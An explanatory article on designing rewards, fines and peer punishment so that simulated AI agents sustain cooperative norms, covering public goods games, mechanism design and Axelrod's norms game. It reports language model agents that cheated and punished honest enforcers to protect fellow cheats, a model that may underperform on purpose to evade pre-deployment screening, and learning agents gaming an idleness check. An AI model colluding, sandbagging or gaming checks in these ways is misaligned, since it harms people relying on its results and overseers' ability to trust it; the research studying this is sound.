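# Designing incentives and punishments so that AI agents develop cooperative norms

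## Social dilemmas, norms and what a designer can change

Research on designing incentives for cooperation among AI agents spans game theory, economics and AI safety. It studies shared environments where each agent can often gain by acting in ways that leave the group worse off. Researchers change the environment, for instance by adding rewards, fines, reputations or a power to punish, and watch whether cooperative behaviour spreads and lasts. In the 1980s the agents were simple strategies in a simulation. Later work used reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions bring them reward. Many recent experiments use language model agents, large language models that read a description of their situation and choose what to do. Economists and biologists had worked out much of the logic for people and animals before anyone applied it to software.

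In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely with two conditions. An agent that switches from defecting to cooperating always raises the group's total, and everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. In the strict version, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is also better for the individual whatever the others do. The paper also allows a partial version, where defecting is better only against some choices by the others. Its example is the stag hunt, in which a hunter who trusts the rest to hold their posts does best by holding too. A designer facing a stag hunt may only need to make the agents confident that the others will cooperate, whereas in a strict dilemma even a confident agent has reason to defect.

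Game theorists use equilibrium to describe where such a situation settles. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In a strict dilemma, every agent defects in equilibrium, even though all of them would do better if they all cooperated.

Human groups often escape social dilemmas through norms. A norm is a shared pattern of behaviour that group members expect of one another and back with sanctions, which are rewards or penalties from peers or an institution. According to *Cooperative Infrastructure*, part of a Cooperative AI Foundation course, norms always rely on enforcement, typically by the group's own members. A designer can build an automatic fine into the environment, or can give agents the means to sanction each other and hope that a norm forms. Agents may behave very well under an automatic fine without sharing any norm, so it is useful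 to check how they behave after the fine is removed. Cooperation can also be harmful, as when agents that should be competing collude at the expense of people outside their group.

### The public goods game

The public goods game is a social dilemma small enough to work through by hand. Each of N agents starts a round with e tokens and puts some number c of them into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor α, larger than 1 but smaller than N, and shares the result equally among all the agents, whoever paid in. An agent's payoff for the round is the tokens it kept plus its share of the multiplied pool:

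payoff = (e − c) + α × (sum of all contributions) / N

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a version of this game with seven language model agents, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. If all seven play in one group, each token contributed becomes 1.6 tokens, a gain of 0.6 for the group. But the giver gets back only a seventh of the 1.6, about 0.23, and so loses about 0.77 whatever the others do. An agent that withholds all 20 tokens therefore ends the round with about 15.4 more than if it had contributed them. If all seven withhold everything, each finishes with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would have had if all had contributed everything. An agent that contributed all its tokens while the others withheld theirs would finish with about 4.6.

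An agent that benefits from others' cooperation without contributing is a free rider. To deal with free riders, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents see who contributed what and then spend tokens to punish others, with each token spent removing three from the target. Economists call this costly punishment because the punisher pays to impose the penalty. Five punishment tokens remove 15, just less than the free rider gained, while six remove 18, which is enough to make free riding unprofitable.

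| What happens in the round | Free rider | Each contributor | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven contribute 20 | – | 32.0 | 224 |
| One withholds, nobody punishes | 47.4 | 27.4 | 212 |
| One withholds, six contributors spend one punishment token each | 29.4 | 26.4 | 188 |
| Nobody contributes | 20.0 | – | 140 |

(The table leaves out an extra 20 tokens that the experiment gave to agents in the group with punishment, to pay for sanctions.)

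In the right-hand column, the free rider cost the group 12 tokens, and punishing it cost another 24. Punishment on these terms is worthwhile only if the threat of it changes behaviour in later rounds, so that agents seldom have to punish. *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004) reports that in experiments with people, sanctions by individuals raise contributions but usually bring little or no net gain, because punishment is costly and is sometimes aimed at the wrong people, including high contributors.

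### How large a penalty has to be

Six tokens are enough only if detection is certain. The general rule comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view offenders differ from other people in their benefits and costs, and their basic motives can be the same as anyone's. For an agent that cares only about its average payoff, the condition for deterrence is

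probability of detection × size of penalty > gain from the violation

If free riding gains an agent 15.4 tokens and the chance of detection is one in two, the penalty must exceed 30.9 tokens to deter it, and punishers must spend 11 tokens, up from six. If the chance is one in four, the penalty must exceed 61.7 tokens. The free rider has only 47.4 tokens at the end of the round, so punishers cannot impose a penalty that large unless they can also take its savings from earlier rounds. Once the chance of detection falls below about one in three, taking everything the free rider earned in the round is not enough to deter it.

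Mistakes by the enforcer also weaken deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, consider an enforcer who sometimes clears the guilty and sometimes convicts the innocent. Wrongful acquittals lower the expected fine for a violation. Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence too, because an agent that may be fined anyway has less to lose by committing a violation. Deterrence depends on the difference between the expected fines for violating and for complying, so the left-hand side of the condition is multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates. If the enforcer examines everyone and makes each kind of error a tenth of the time, the factor is 0.8, and deterring the free rider in the example takes seven punishment tokens instead of six. If the error rates add up to one, an innocent agent is as likely to be fined as a guilty one, and no fine deters anybody.

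Very large penalties may not make up for poor detection when the offenders are AI agents. Becker showed that if offenders respond only to the probability of punishment multiplied by its size, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those very heavily. But offenders who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, and designers often don't know what attitude to risk to assume for AI agents. Reinforcement learning agents raise a more basic problem, since they learn from penalties they have received, and a very rare penalty gives them little to learn from.

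How a fine varies with the shortfall matters as well as its size. If the fine is 18 tokens for any shortfall, an agent that is going to fall short may as well withhold everything. The remedy is to make the fine rise with the harm, which Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence. In the example, an agent gains 0.77 for each token it withholds, so a fine of slightly more than that per token makes withholding any amount unprofitable. Legal economists usually want to allow violations whose gain exceeds the harm, so with the detection probability fixed, they set the fine at the harm divided by that probability. In a social dilemma there are no such violations, because the harm to the others is always larger than the gain (27.4 against 15.4 in the example).

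### Who pays for punishment

The example so far assumes that somebody is willing to spend the six tokens. If one contributor punishes the free rider alone, and the free rider contributes in the next round, the punisher has spent 6 tokens and gains 4.6 that round. The other five contributors also gain 4.6 each without spending anything. Together the six gain 27.4, far more than the punishment cost, but the punisher loses unless the good behaviour lasts for at least two rounds and it expects to still be in the group. Even then, it would be better off if another contributor paid for the punishment.

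Punishment is therefore itself a public good, and some agents will be second-order free riders, which cooperate but leave the punishing to others. Price and colleagues (2002) argue that these agents should do better than punishers, which makes it hard to explain how a taste for punishing could have evolved. In the table's example, a single second-order free rider could be enough to unravel cooperation. If one of the six contributors keeps its punishment token, it earns 27.4 while the five punishers earn 26.4. The total penalty drops to 15, and free riding is again more profitable than contributing.

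A metanorm addresses this by punishing agents who fail to punish, but enforcing it also lowers the punisher's own payoff. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) points out that this threatens an infinite regress, with third-order free riders undermining the punishment of second-order ones. It also points out that when everyone contributes, there is nobody to punish, so agents that would punish behave the same as agents that wouldn't. The number of non-punishers can then drift upwards unnoticed until there are too few punishers to deter free riders.

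People punish free riders even when it costs them money, and this raises contributions. If all players were selfish, nobody would pay to punish, and since everyone could foresee this, the threat would have no effect. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students play the game in groups of four, for ten periods with punishment and ten without. Without punishment, contributions fell to very low levels. With it, groups kept average contributions between 50 and 95 per cent of their tokens. Even when Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups every period, so that a punisher could hardly expect to profit from the target's reform, contributions averaged 58 per cent with punishment, two to four times the level without it. Players also punished free riders more heavily the further their contributions fell below those of the cooperators.

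This is strong evidence about people, but it doesn't automatically apply to software. The result depends on a willingness to pay to punish that the participants already had, and an AI agent may or may not have anything like it.

### What mechanism design assumes

The general theory of choosing rules is mechanism design, which Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, calls the "engineering" side of economic theory. A mechanism designer starts with a desired outcome and looks for an institution that would produce it, whereas most economists try to predict what an existing institution will produce. A mechanism is the set of rules a designer adds to an environment to determine what agents can do, see, gain and lose. The designer aims to choose rules under which agents, each doing what is best for itself, reach the intended outcome as an equilibrium.

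Private information makes this hard. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007), written when Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson won the prize for this theory, illustrates the problem with the sale of a piano. The seller and buyer each know only their own valuation. Both name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between. If both bid honestly, they would trade whenever the buyer values the piano more. But the seller gains by overstating and the buyer by understating, so some worthwhile sales don't happen. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even in the best equilibrium they trade only when the buyer's valuation is higher by at least a quarter. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary mechanism can produce larger expected gains from trade than this equilibrium does.

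Rules are "incentive compatible" when honesty is each participant's best policy. The revelation principle lets a designer searching for the best mechanism consider only incentive-compatible ones in which participants report what they know. Even then, the outcome the designer wants may be only one of several equilibria. In the public goods game, an automatic fine of more than 0.77 per withheld token avoids this problem because it makes contributing the best choice whatever the others do. If the agents have to do the punishing themselves, a group in which nobody contributes and nobody punishes is still in equilibrium, however little punishment costs, so giving agents the means to punish is not enough to move the group out of it.

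Mechanism design relies on two assumptions that may not hold for AI agents. The first, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, is that a designer at the top can set the rules of the game. Agents from many companies meeting on the open internet may have no such designer, and a platform owner who does have control may not want to promote cooperation. The second is that participants' preferences are fixed. The Academy's account predicts the outcome of each rule "for given assumptions about participants' preferences and beliefs", so the designer chooses rules to suit those preferences and doesn't try to change them.

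### Payoffs, selection and dispositions

Designers of AI systems have more options than that. They can change the payoffs agents face, as the fines above do. They can change which strategies survive by deciding which agents get copied into the next generation. They can also choose which dispositions to train into a model before it meets any other agent. Experiments often combine these methods, but distinguishing them is useful because each can fail while the others work.

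Under selection, strategies that earn more become more common in the next generation, even if the agents never reason about incentives. Sigmund and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who met in groups of five. Players copied those who earned more rather than choosing an institution on its merits. Some strategies punished free riders afterward. Others paid into a punishment fund beforehand, which reveals who hasn't paid even when everyone contributes to the public good. Players who contribute to the public good but not to punishment are called second-order free riders. When they went unpunished, the strategies that punished afterward prevailed most of the time, but cooperation kept breaking down and re-forming. When they were fined too, the fund took over and was very stable, but average income was lower. Neither kind of punishment survived unless players could opt out of the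 game. The outcome depended on the copying rules and the option to leave, so a designer who controls those can change it without giving the agents better motives.

Changing an agent's disposition means changing what it is trying to achieve. Huang and colleagues represent a prosocial agent as one that maximises its own payoff plus λ times the group's total payoff. In the seven-agent example, contributing a token lowers the giver's payoff by 0.77 and raises the group's total by 0.6, so an agent contributes once λ exceeds about 1.3, even without a fine. They argue for prosocial agents on the grounds that rules can't cover every contingency. For example, two firms' AI agents might work on a software project under a contract that forbids outright defection, but because their effort can't be verified, both put in less than they should. Huang and colleagues prove that in such conditions every available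 mechanism leaves some welfare unrealised, and that sufficiently prosocial agents can recover it.

The theorem is less sweeping than it sounds. It assumes that, under any rule the designer can write, there are circumstances in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium, and the loss follows almost directly from that premise. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the premise fails if rules can cover everything that matters, or if the designer can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. How much real rules leave out is an empirical question. Their experiments do support the practical point. In a simulated commons run by language models, prosocial agents earned more collectively and depleted the resource less than selfish ones under every contract arrangement tested. Huang and colleagues also warn that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless there is a way to certify which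 agents are which. The agent with 47.4 tokens in the table above, which is grouped with six cooperators, illustrates this risk.

An agent's dispositions also determine whether payoffs affect its behaviour at all. Every calculation here assumes that agents want tokens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' prompts give the rules and history of the game but deliberately leave out any goal, so whether a model tries to maximise its own tokens or the group's depends on its training and on how it interprets the situation. A fine that satisfies the deterrence condition may have no effect on an agent that doesn't care about losing tokens.

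Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, try to extend classical mechanism design to AI agents when the designer has only a probability distribution over what an agent wants and what it can do. An agent can hide a capability but can't fake one it lacks, which is enough to recover a version of the revelation principle. What the designer can achieve depends on how ability and preference are related. In their example of a model that may underperform on purpose, testing before deployment screens out misaligned agents if the more capable ones are also less biased. If the more capable ones are more biased, asking agents to reveal their type is futile, and the best the designer can do is offer every agent the same limited set of permissions. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody quite knows what an AI system's preferences are, because they emerge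 from training to predict text, later training modifies them in complicated ways, and measured preferences can depend on the prompt. Their results therefore hold for a given set of instructions. The model is also static, so an agent that gets a new prompt or more training may need a new analysis. The economist who writes the newsletter Knowledge Problem points out a related gap: the designer's beliefs are fixed at the start, and nobody in the model has the authority to revise the rules when conditions change.

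## Axelrod's norms game and the punishment of those who do not punish

The political scientist Robert Axelrod introduced metanorms in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). He used a computer simulation to test whether a norm against defecting can survive when only the agents themselves can enforce it and punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. Each agent inherits a simple strategy rather than reasoning about what to do, and selection determines which strategies spread.

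### The norms game

Twenty agents play the norms game, and each inherits two traits. Boldness is an agent's willingness to defect, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defector it has seen. Both range from 0 to 1 in steps of a seventh. On each agent's turn, the program draws a random number S between 0 and 1, which is the chance that each other agent would see a defection. The agent defects if its boldness is higher than S. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1. Every agent that sees the defection can then give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector. Galán and Izquierdo (2005) set out these rules in full in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, for which they rebuilt the model.

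Suppose an agent with boldness 4/7 (about 0.57) faces an S of 0.4. It defects, and about eight of the other 19 agents see it. If every agent's vengefulness is 2/7, about two of those eight punish it. The middle column below gives the resulting scores, and the right-hand column adds the metanorm, introduced later.

| Agents | Norms game | With the metanorm |
|---|---|---|
| The defector | −15 | −15 |
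| Two that saw it and punished | −3 each | about −4 each |
| Six that saw it and did nothing | −1 each | about −20 each |
| Eleven that did not see it | −1 each | about −2 each |
| Group total | −38 | −170 |

The defector would have done better to cooperate. But the two punishers also finish 2 points behind the six second-order free riders, which saw the defection and did not punish it.

Each agent gets one turn per round, and a generation lasts four rounds. The program then makes two copies of each agent that scored at least one standard deviation above the average, no copies of those at least one standard deviation below it, and one copy of each of the rest. Six binary digits encode each agent's traits, and each digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping when copied, so about one digit changes per generation across the whole population.

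Vengefulness declines under these rules because punishers lose points that other agents keep. If the whole population has boldness 4/7, an agent that always punishes sees about three defections a round and loses about 25 points a generation by punishing them. An agent that never punishes loses nothing this way and benefits just as much from the deterrence. But selection depends on relative scores, so an agent that gives up 2 points to take 9 from a single rival can gain an advantage. Galán and Izquierdo show that this advantage disappears when there are many defectors to punish.

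As vengefulness falls, boldness starts to pay. A defection puts the defector 4 points ahead of the others, since it gains 3 and they each lose 1. With average vengefulness V, it then expects to lose 19 × 9 × S × V to punishment, while the others spend an average of 2 × S × V each on punishing it. So the defector stays ahead if

4 > 169 × S × V

When average vengefulness is 2/7, this holds only if S is below about 0.08. When average vengefulness is below about 0.024, this holds even for a defection that everyone sees.

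Axelrod ran this game five times for 100 generations each, and the runs ended in three different ways. He nevertheless concluded that the population would spend most of its time with high boldness and very little vengefulness, a state in which the norm has collapsed.

### Adding the metanorm

In the second version of the game, agents can also punish a witness that fails to punish a defector. Each of the 18 remaining agents has the same chance S of noticing the failure, and any that notice can give up 2 points to take 9 from the witness. In the example, about two agents punish each of the six passive witnesses, so each witness loses about 18 points instead of the 2 it would have lost by punishing the defector.

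Axelrod avoided the infinite regress by assuming that one trait, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment, so no agent can punish defectors while sparing those who let defectors off. The agents established the norm in all five runs of 100 generations. Axelrod concluded that the metanorms game "can prevent defections if the initial conditions are favourable enough".

### What happened when the model ran for longer

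Galán and Izquierdo ran each game 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which would have been impossible on a computer in 1986. In the basic norms game, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had concluded. They also showed mathematically that, if traits can take any value between 0 and 1, full boldness with no vengefulness is the game's only evolutionarily stable state (one that a single mutant cannot invade).

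Axelrod's conclusion about metanorms did not hold in longer runs. After 100 generations nearly every population had established the norm, as in his runs, but over the long term the norm usually collapsed. Initial conditions made no difference in the long run, because mutation can take the population from any state to any other. The metanorm can delay a collapse, but it doesn't prevent one under Axelrod's own settings.

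The collapse begins once the norm has made defections rare. The metanorm creates a second stable state, in which every agent is fully vengeful and defects only if S, the chance that any given agent sees the defection, is below 4/169, or about 0.024. Because those defections are so hard to see, other agents are also unlikely to notice when a witness ignores one. In this state, a witness that ignores a defection saves the 2 points it would lose by punishing, but expects to lose about 2.6 points to punishment by others. If boldness drifts down to half the 4/169 threshold, the expected loss is only about 1.3 points, and forgiving agents get ahead. Often there are no defections, and vengefulness can then drift downwards by chance, as Sigmund and colleagues described in public goods games.

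A larger temptation to defect therefore helps the norm survive. When Galán and Izquierdo raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10, agents established the norm and kept it in almost all runs. Agents now risked defecting even when S, the chance that any given agent would see them, was as high as 0.065, and a witness who ignored a typical defection lost about 7 points. Lowering the penalty for defecting had a similar effect. The deterrence condition would suggest the opposite because it assumes that agents will punish defectors. Where agents police each other, it might be worth staging occasional violations to identify, before a real one occurs, any agents that have stopped enforcing the rules.

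Other changes made the norm more fragile. It collapsed much sooner with a tenth of the mutation rate, because the population had longer to drift between mutations. It also collapsed quickly when Galán and Izquierdo divided by ten the points lost by both the metapunisher and the agent it punishes. They thought this more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom grumble at those who didn't complain. Axelrod's payoffs are extreme, since an agent can gain at most 3 points a round by defecting but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. Under an equally reasonable copying rule, which repeatedly picks two agents at random and copies the higher scorer, the norm almost always ended up collapsing.

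Galán and Izquierdo also doubted that the norm could last if agents could punish defectors without punishing non-punishers, though they argued this rather than simulating it. Their doubt matters for language model agents, which have no single trait that links both kinds of punishment.

### Language model agents that defended cheating

Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, rebuilt the norms game with seven agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each agent either takes a test, which earns about 50 points, or cheats, which earns about 30 more. The game then announces the scores and who cheated, so cheating is always detected. In the discussion that follows, the agent whose turn it is can choose the next speaker or give up 20 points to take 90 from an agent it names. These payoffs are ten times Axelrod's. The prompt sets each agent's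 levels of boldness and vengefulness, for example "5 out of 7".

Horiguchi and colleagues ran ten games with each combination of high and low boldness and vengefulness. The bold and vengeful groups punished most, as their prompts would suggest, but their games varied widely. In two of their ten games, nobody punished anyone. In two others, nearly every agent cheated, and the rest punished any agent that punished cheating because they judged that it had disrupted order. In two more, an honest agent punished a cheat and another cheat retaliated. The retaliating agents' written reasoning showed that they were protecting fellow cheats to raise their own scores.

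Horiguchi and colleagues regard this punishment of enforcers as a type of metanorm that emerged from discussion. It is the opposite of Axelrod's metanorm, which punishes agents that fail to enforce, but its incentives are just as strong. An honest agent loses 20 points when it punishes a cheat and another 90 if one other agent retaliates, for a total loss of 110. The cheat loses 90 but keeps the 30 it gained, for a net loss of 60.

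Metanorms can protect a harmful norm because the mechanism does not depend on the norm being good. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made the general point in their 1992 paper, "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups". Anagnou and Salge (2026) explain in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whatever its other consequences, and that historical accident determines which behaviour a group ends up enforcing. A designer who gives agents the means to punish therefore makes norms easier to sustain without choosing which norm the agents will sustain.

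It also matters who the cheating harms. In Axelrod's game, every agent loses 16 points a round when all defect, even before any punishment. Horiguchi and colleagues include no such harm in their listed payoffs, so seven cheating agents would average about 80 points each and seven honest agents about 50. Any harm would fall on people outside the group who relied on the test scores. The agents that defended cheating were arguably cooperating very well with each other, in a way that amounts to collusion.

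Horiguchi and colleagues' results are thin evidence about how language models behave in general. Their games used seven agents and a single model that is now far behind the best ones, and agents punished those who had punished cheating in four games out of ten. In one of those four, everyone punished everyone else, so it is hard to tell whether the agents had a norm against enforcement or were punishing indiscriminately. It would help to run the test Anagnou and Salge propose, which removes the agents' means of affecting each other to see whether the pattern disappears, but Horiguchi and colleagues didn't try this. They also ran five trials in which short written personalities evolved over 40 generations. One trial ended with a high proportion of cheats, while two quickly eliminated them, which suggests that similar groups can settle on different norms.

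Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment directly. The closest later study, *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025), had eight agents running on Llama 3, an open model from Meta, split restaurant bills. Some agents followed Boyd and Richerson's "moralist" strategy. They ordered the cheap meal and punished agents that ordered the expensive one, agents that failed to punish those who ordered it, and agents that failed to punish those non-punishers. When the researchers let the model set the size of the penalties, agents that defect until someone punishes them took over. When the researchers fixed the penalty at three or six times the cost of punishing, cooperative strategies replaced the defectors.

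That result fits the theory, but it comes from only six simulations of ten rounds each. The prompts also told agents which strategy to follow, and a formula determined when they switched to one with a higher payoff. The study therefore shows that Llama 3 can carry out a metanorm it has been given, but provides little evidence about whether language models would come up with one or which behaviour they would use it to enforce.

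### Punishment of cooperators among people

People also punish those who behave well. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the public goods game in groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member, and each token spent on punishment removed three from the target. The researchers called punishment antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Antisocial punishment occurred in every city, and in some, players punished high contributors as harshly as free riders.

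The effect of punishment varied widely between cities. Students in Boston contributed an average of 18 of their 20 tokens when punishment was available, up from 9.3 without it. Students in Athens contributed 5.7 with punishment and 6.4 without. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90, and in five of the 16 cities the option to punish did not significantly increase contributions. Punishment also widened the gap between cities, since average contributions without it ranged only from 4.9 to 11.5 tokens.

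Revenge is the most likely explanation for antisocial punishment in most of the cities. Players who had received more punishment in one round did more of it in the next, even though the game didn't reveal who had punished them. Retaliation should be even easier in discussions like Horiguchi and colleagues', where agents punish each other by name. According to the review *Punishment*, most studies that find punishment increases cooperation prevent the targets from retaliating, so punishment may help less among agents that can retaliate. The review also mentions signs that studies finding a benefit were more likely to be published.

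Antisocial punishment, the punishment of cooperators, was harsher where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. These are correlations, so low cooperation might be either a cause or a result of this punishment. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* varied the level of cooperation directly in an experiment and found that more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment. This makes it less likely that low cooperation caused the punishment in places like Athens.

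Language models may punish cooperators for different reasons than people do. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran Herrmann and colleagues' game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. Punishment raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the models' contributions slightly at every size. Three of the sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, while the largest did the reverse. Being punished was almost unrelated to punishing others in the next round, so revenge doesn't explain the pattern. The pattern changed direction from one size to another, so it's probably a poor guide to how a current model would behave.

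Current models seem to misjudge how readily people enforce norms. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, how observers would react to 450 everyday norm violations. The models predicted sanctions in many cases where people expected observers to do nothing. The study measured what models expect of people, not how the models themselves act, but it is a reason to be careful about using simulated societies to test whether a human or mixed group would enforce a norm.

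Changing the task can make antisocial punishment less damaging. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran experiments in southern Europe, where such punishment is common. Antisocial punishment undermined cooperation in a standard public goods game, as in earlier studies. But when the lowest contribution determined the outcome for the whole group, sanctions raised contributions substantially and players needed to punish less.

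A designer can also assign punishment to a third party instead of leaving it to individuals. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) let people choose between punishing others themselves and paying a third party to do it. Most chose the third party when it also punished cooperators who didn't pay for enforcement, even though they had to keep paying when there were no defectors. Like the punishment fund in Sigmund and colleagues' simulation, this arrangement shows who has stopped paying, which addresses the weakness that Galán and Izquierdo found in Axelrod's metanorm.

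## Reinforcement learning agents that learn norms from public punishment

In Axelrod's game, the rules fix what counts as a defection, but in most real groups a newcomer has to work out what the others disapprove of, often by watching whom they punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built reinforcement learning agents that learn norms this way. Each agent has its own neural network and keeps its rewards private, but every agent can see every punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues had in mind settings such as roads shared by human drivers and self-driving cars from competing companies. The companies may not want to share their cars' reward functions and people have no way to share theirs, but everyone nearby can hear when one driver punishes another by honking.

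### How the agents learn what to punish

The agents move around a two-dimensional world and can zap each other at short range. Whenever one agent has another in range, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it zapped the other, then sends the record to all the agents. Zapping counts as disapproval, and not zapping counts as approval.

Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, a neural network that looks at the scene just before the decision and outputs a number p between 0 and 1. A higher p means that the group is more likely to punish what the scene shows. Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss:

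loss = −log(p) if a zap followed, or −log(1 − p) if none did

If p is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 when a zap followed and about 2.3 when none did, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

Vinitsky and colleagues trained the classifier on far fewer zaps than non-zaps (32 against 1,024 per batch) but gave the two groups equal total weight. A p above 0.5 therefore means that similar scenes draw zaps more often than average, not that a zap is more likely than not. For example, if agents zap 3 per cent of the agents in range but 4 per cent of the grey ones, a well-trained classifier will label being grey as disapproved.

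Each agent also receives an internal reward for punishing in line with its classifier:

- +α for zapping when p is at least 0.5
- −β for zapping when p is below 0.5
- 0 for not zapping

In one of the two games, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, while eating a berry brings 1 or 2 points.

With these two additions, a slight early tendency can grow into a norm. At first the agents zap almost at random, but some behaviour happens to get zapped slightly more often. The classifiers learn this difference, and the internal reward leads agents to zap that behaviour more, which makes the pattern easier to learn. Agents also learn to avoid whatever gets them zapped. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

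The internal reward also discourages second-order free riding, since an agent that leaves punishment to others doesn't receive α. But the designer has supplied this motive and the agents can't lose it, whereas vengefulness in Axelrod's game could die out. The experiment therefore tests which norms agents with this motive will enforce, but not how agents might acquire the motive.

### A norm that suited nobody

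In the harvest game, 16 agents share 384 berry patches, which they can replant in red, green or blue. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. Each colour grows faster the more patches it fills, so patches of a single colour produce three times as many berries as an even mix. The agents need to agree on a colour and replant the patches, but each has an incentive to eat while the others plant. In the cleaning game, which has a similar structure, apples grow faster the more the agents concentrate on cleaning one of two types of pollution, and don't grow at all if the agents clean both equally.

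In both games, an agent's colour indicates its latest work and tends to turn grey once the agent goes back to eating, so a grey agent is usually a free rider. A zap freezes its target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards deducts 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

Vinitsky and colleagues compared their agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm but had no classifier or internal reward. They ran the harvest game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times. Groups with the classifier and internal reward earned more in both games, even after subtracting losses from punishment and excluding the internal reward. These groups zapped about as often as the others in the harvest game and more often in the cleaning game, but they differed in whom they zapped.

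In the harvest game, the leading colour's average share of the patches rose above 50 per cent, which is well short of full agreement. If the other two colours split the rest evenly, a 50 per cent share raises total growth by only an eighth over an even mix of the three, so much of the gain probably came from runs where the leading colour's share was well above 50 per cent.

Many groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If every patch is blue, each berry is worth 1 point to everyone. If every patch is red, each berry is worth 2 points to half the agents and 1 to the others, so switching from blue to red would benefit half the group without hurting the rest. Blue is still much better than having no norm. Agents eating at random from an even mix would get about 1.33 points per berry but only a third as many berries, so a fully blue group would score more than twice as much. Once a group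 has settled on blue, an agent that plants another colour risks being zapped. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms.

The method also depended on design choices, the most important of which was to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps in the cleaning game and 100 million in the harvest game. When the researchers let it keep learning in the cleaning game, the group's earnings rose early and then fell quickly. They suggest that once agents stop free riding, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops predicting that the group will disapprove. Rare violations also undermined Axelrod's metanorm, though there the willingness to punish faded. Another possible explanation is that agents kept zapping cooperators by accident while exploring, and the classifier learned to recommend zapping them.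 Freezing the classifier avoids both problems, but it also fixes what the group disapproves of at that point, so agents can't revise it if circumstances change.

Making punishments public also helped. Agents that learned only from punishments they witnessed did better than the baseline but worse than agents with access to every punishment.

In an early version of the harvest game, agents were punished for looking idle, and they also found an easy way to avoid this by rapidly recolouring berries just to avoid looking like free riders. Vinitsky and colleagues fixed this by making agents less likely to turn grey after eating when one colour dominated.

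### Practising on a pointless rule

Punishment teaches a norm only if agents punish well, which they also have to learn. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found that an arbitrary taboo can give agents useful practice at punishing.

In their game, eight agents look for berries worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent starts getting only 1 point per berry. Food is plentiful and the poison harms only the eater, so this is not a social dilemma. The game is hard because an agent eats many other berries before the poison takes effect, so it can't easily tell which one poisoned it.

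The researchers decided which berries were taboo. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the other agents see it change colour, but it can't see the change itself. An agent that zaps another loses 20 points, and its target loses 35. If the target is a marked violator, the agent that zapped it receives those 35 points and so gains 15 overall.

Without any taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. When that berry was taboo, agents were punished soon after eating it and learned to avoid it. When a harmless berry was taboo as well, they learned faster and for a while earned more as a group. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations with one taboo to 15 with two. The populations with two taboos earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, though the difference in the sixth was not significant after correcting for ten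 comparisons.

Agents have to learn to avoid each taboo berry separately, but chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate. Adding a second taboo produces more violations early in training, which gives agents more practice at punishing. Punishment then becomes quicker and more reliable, which makes it easier to learn what to avoid.

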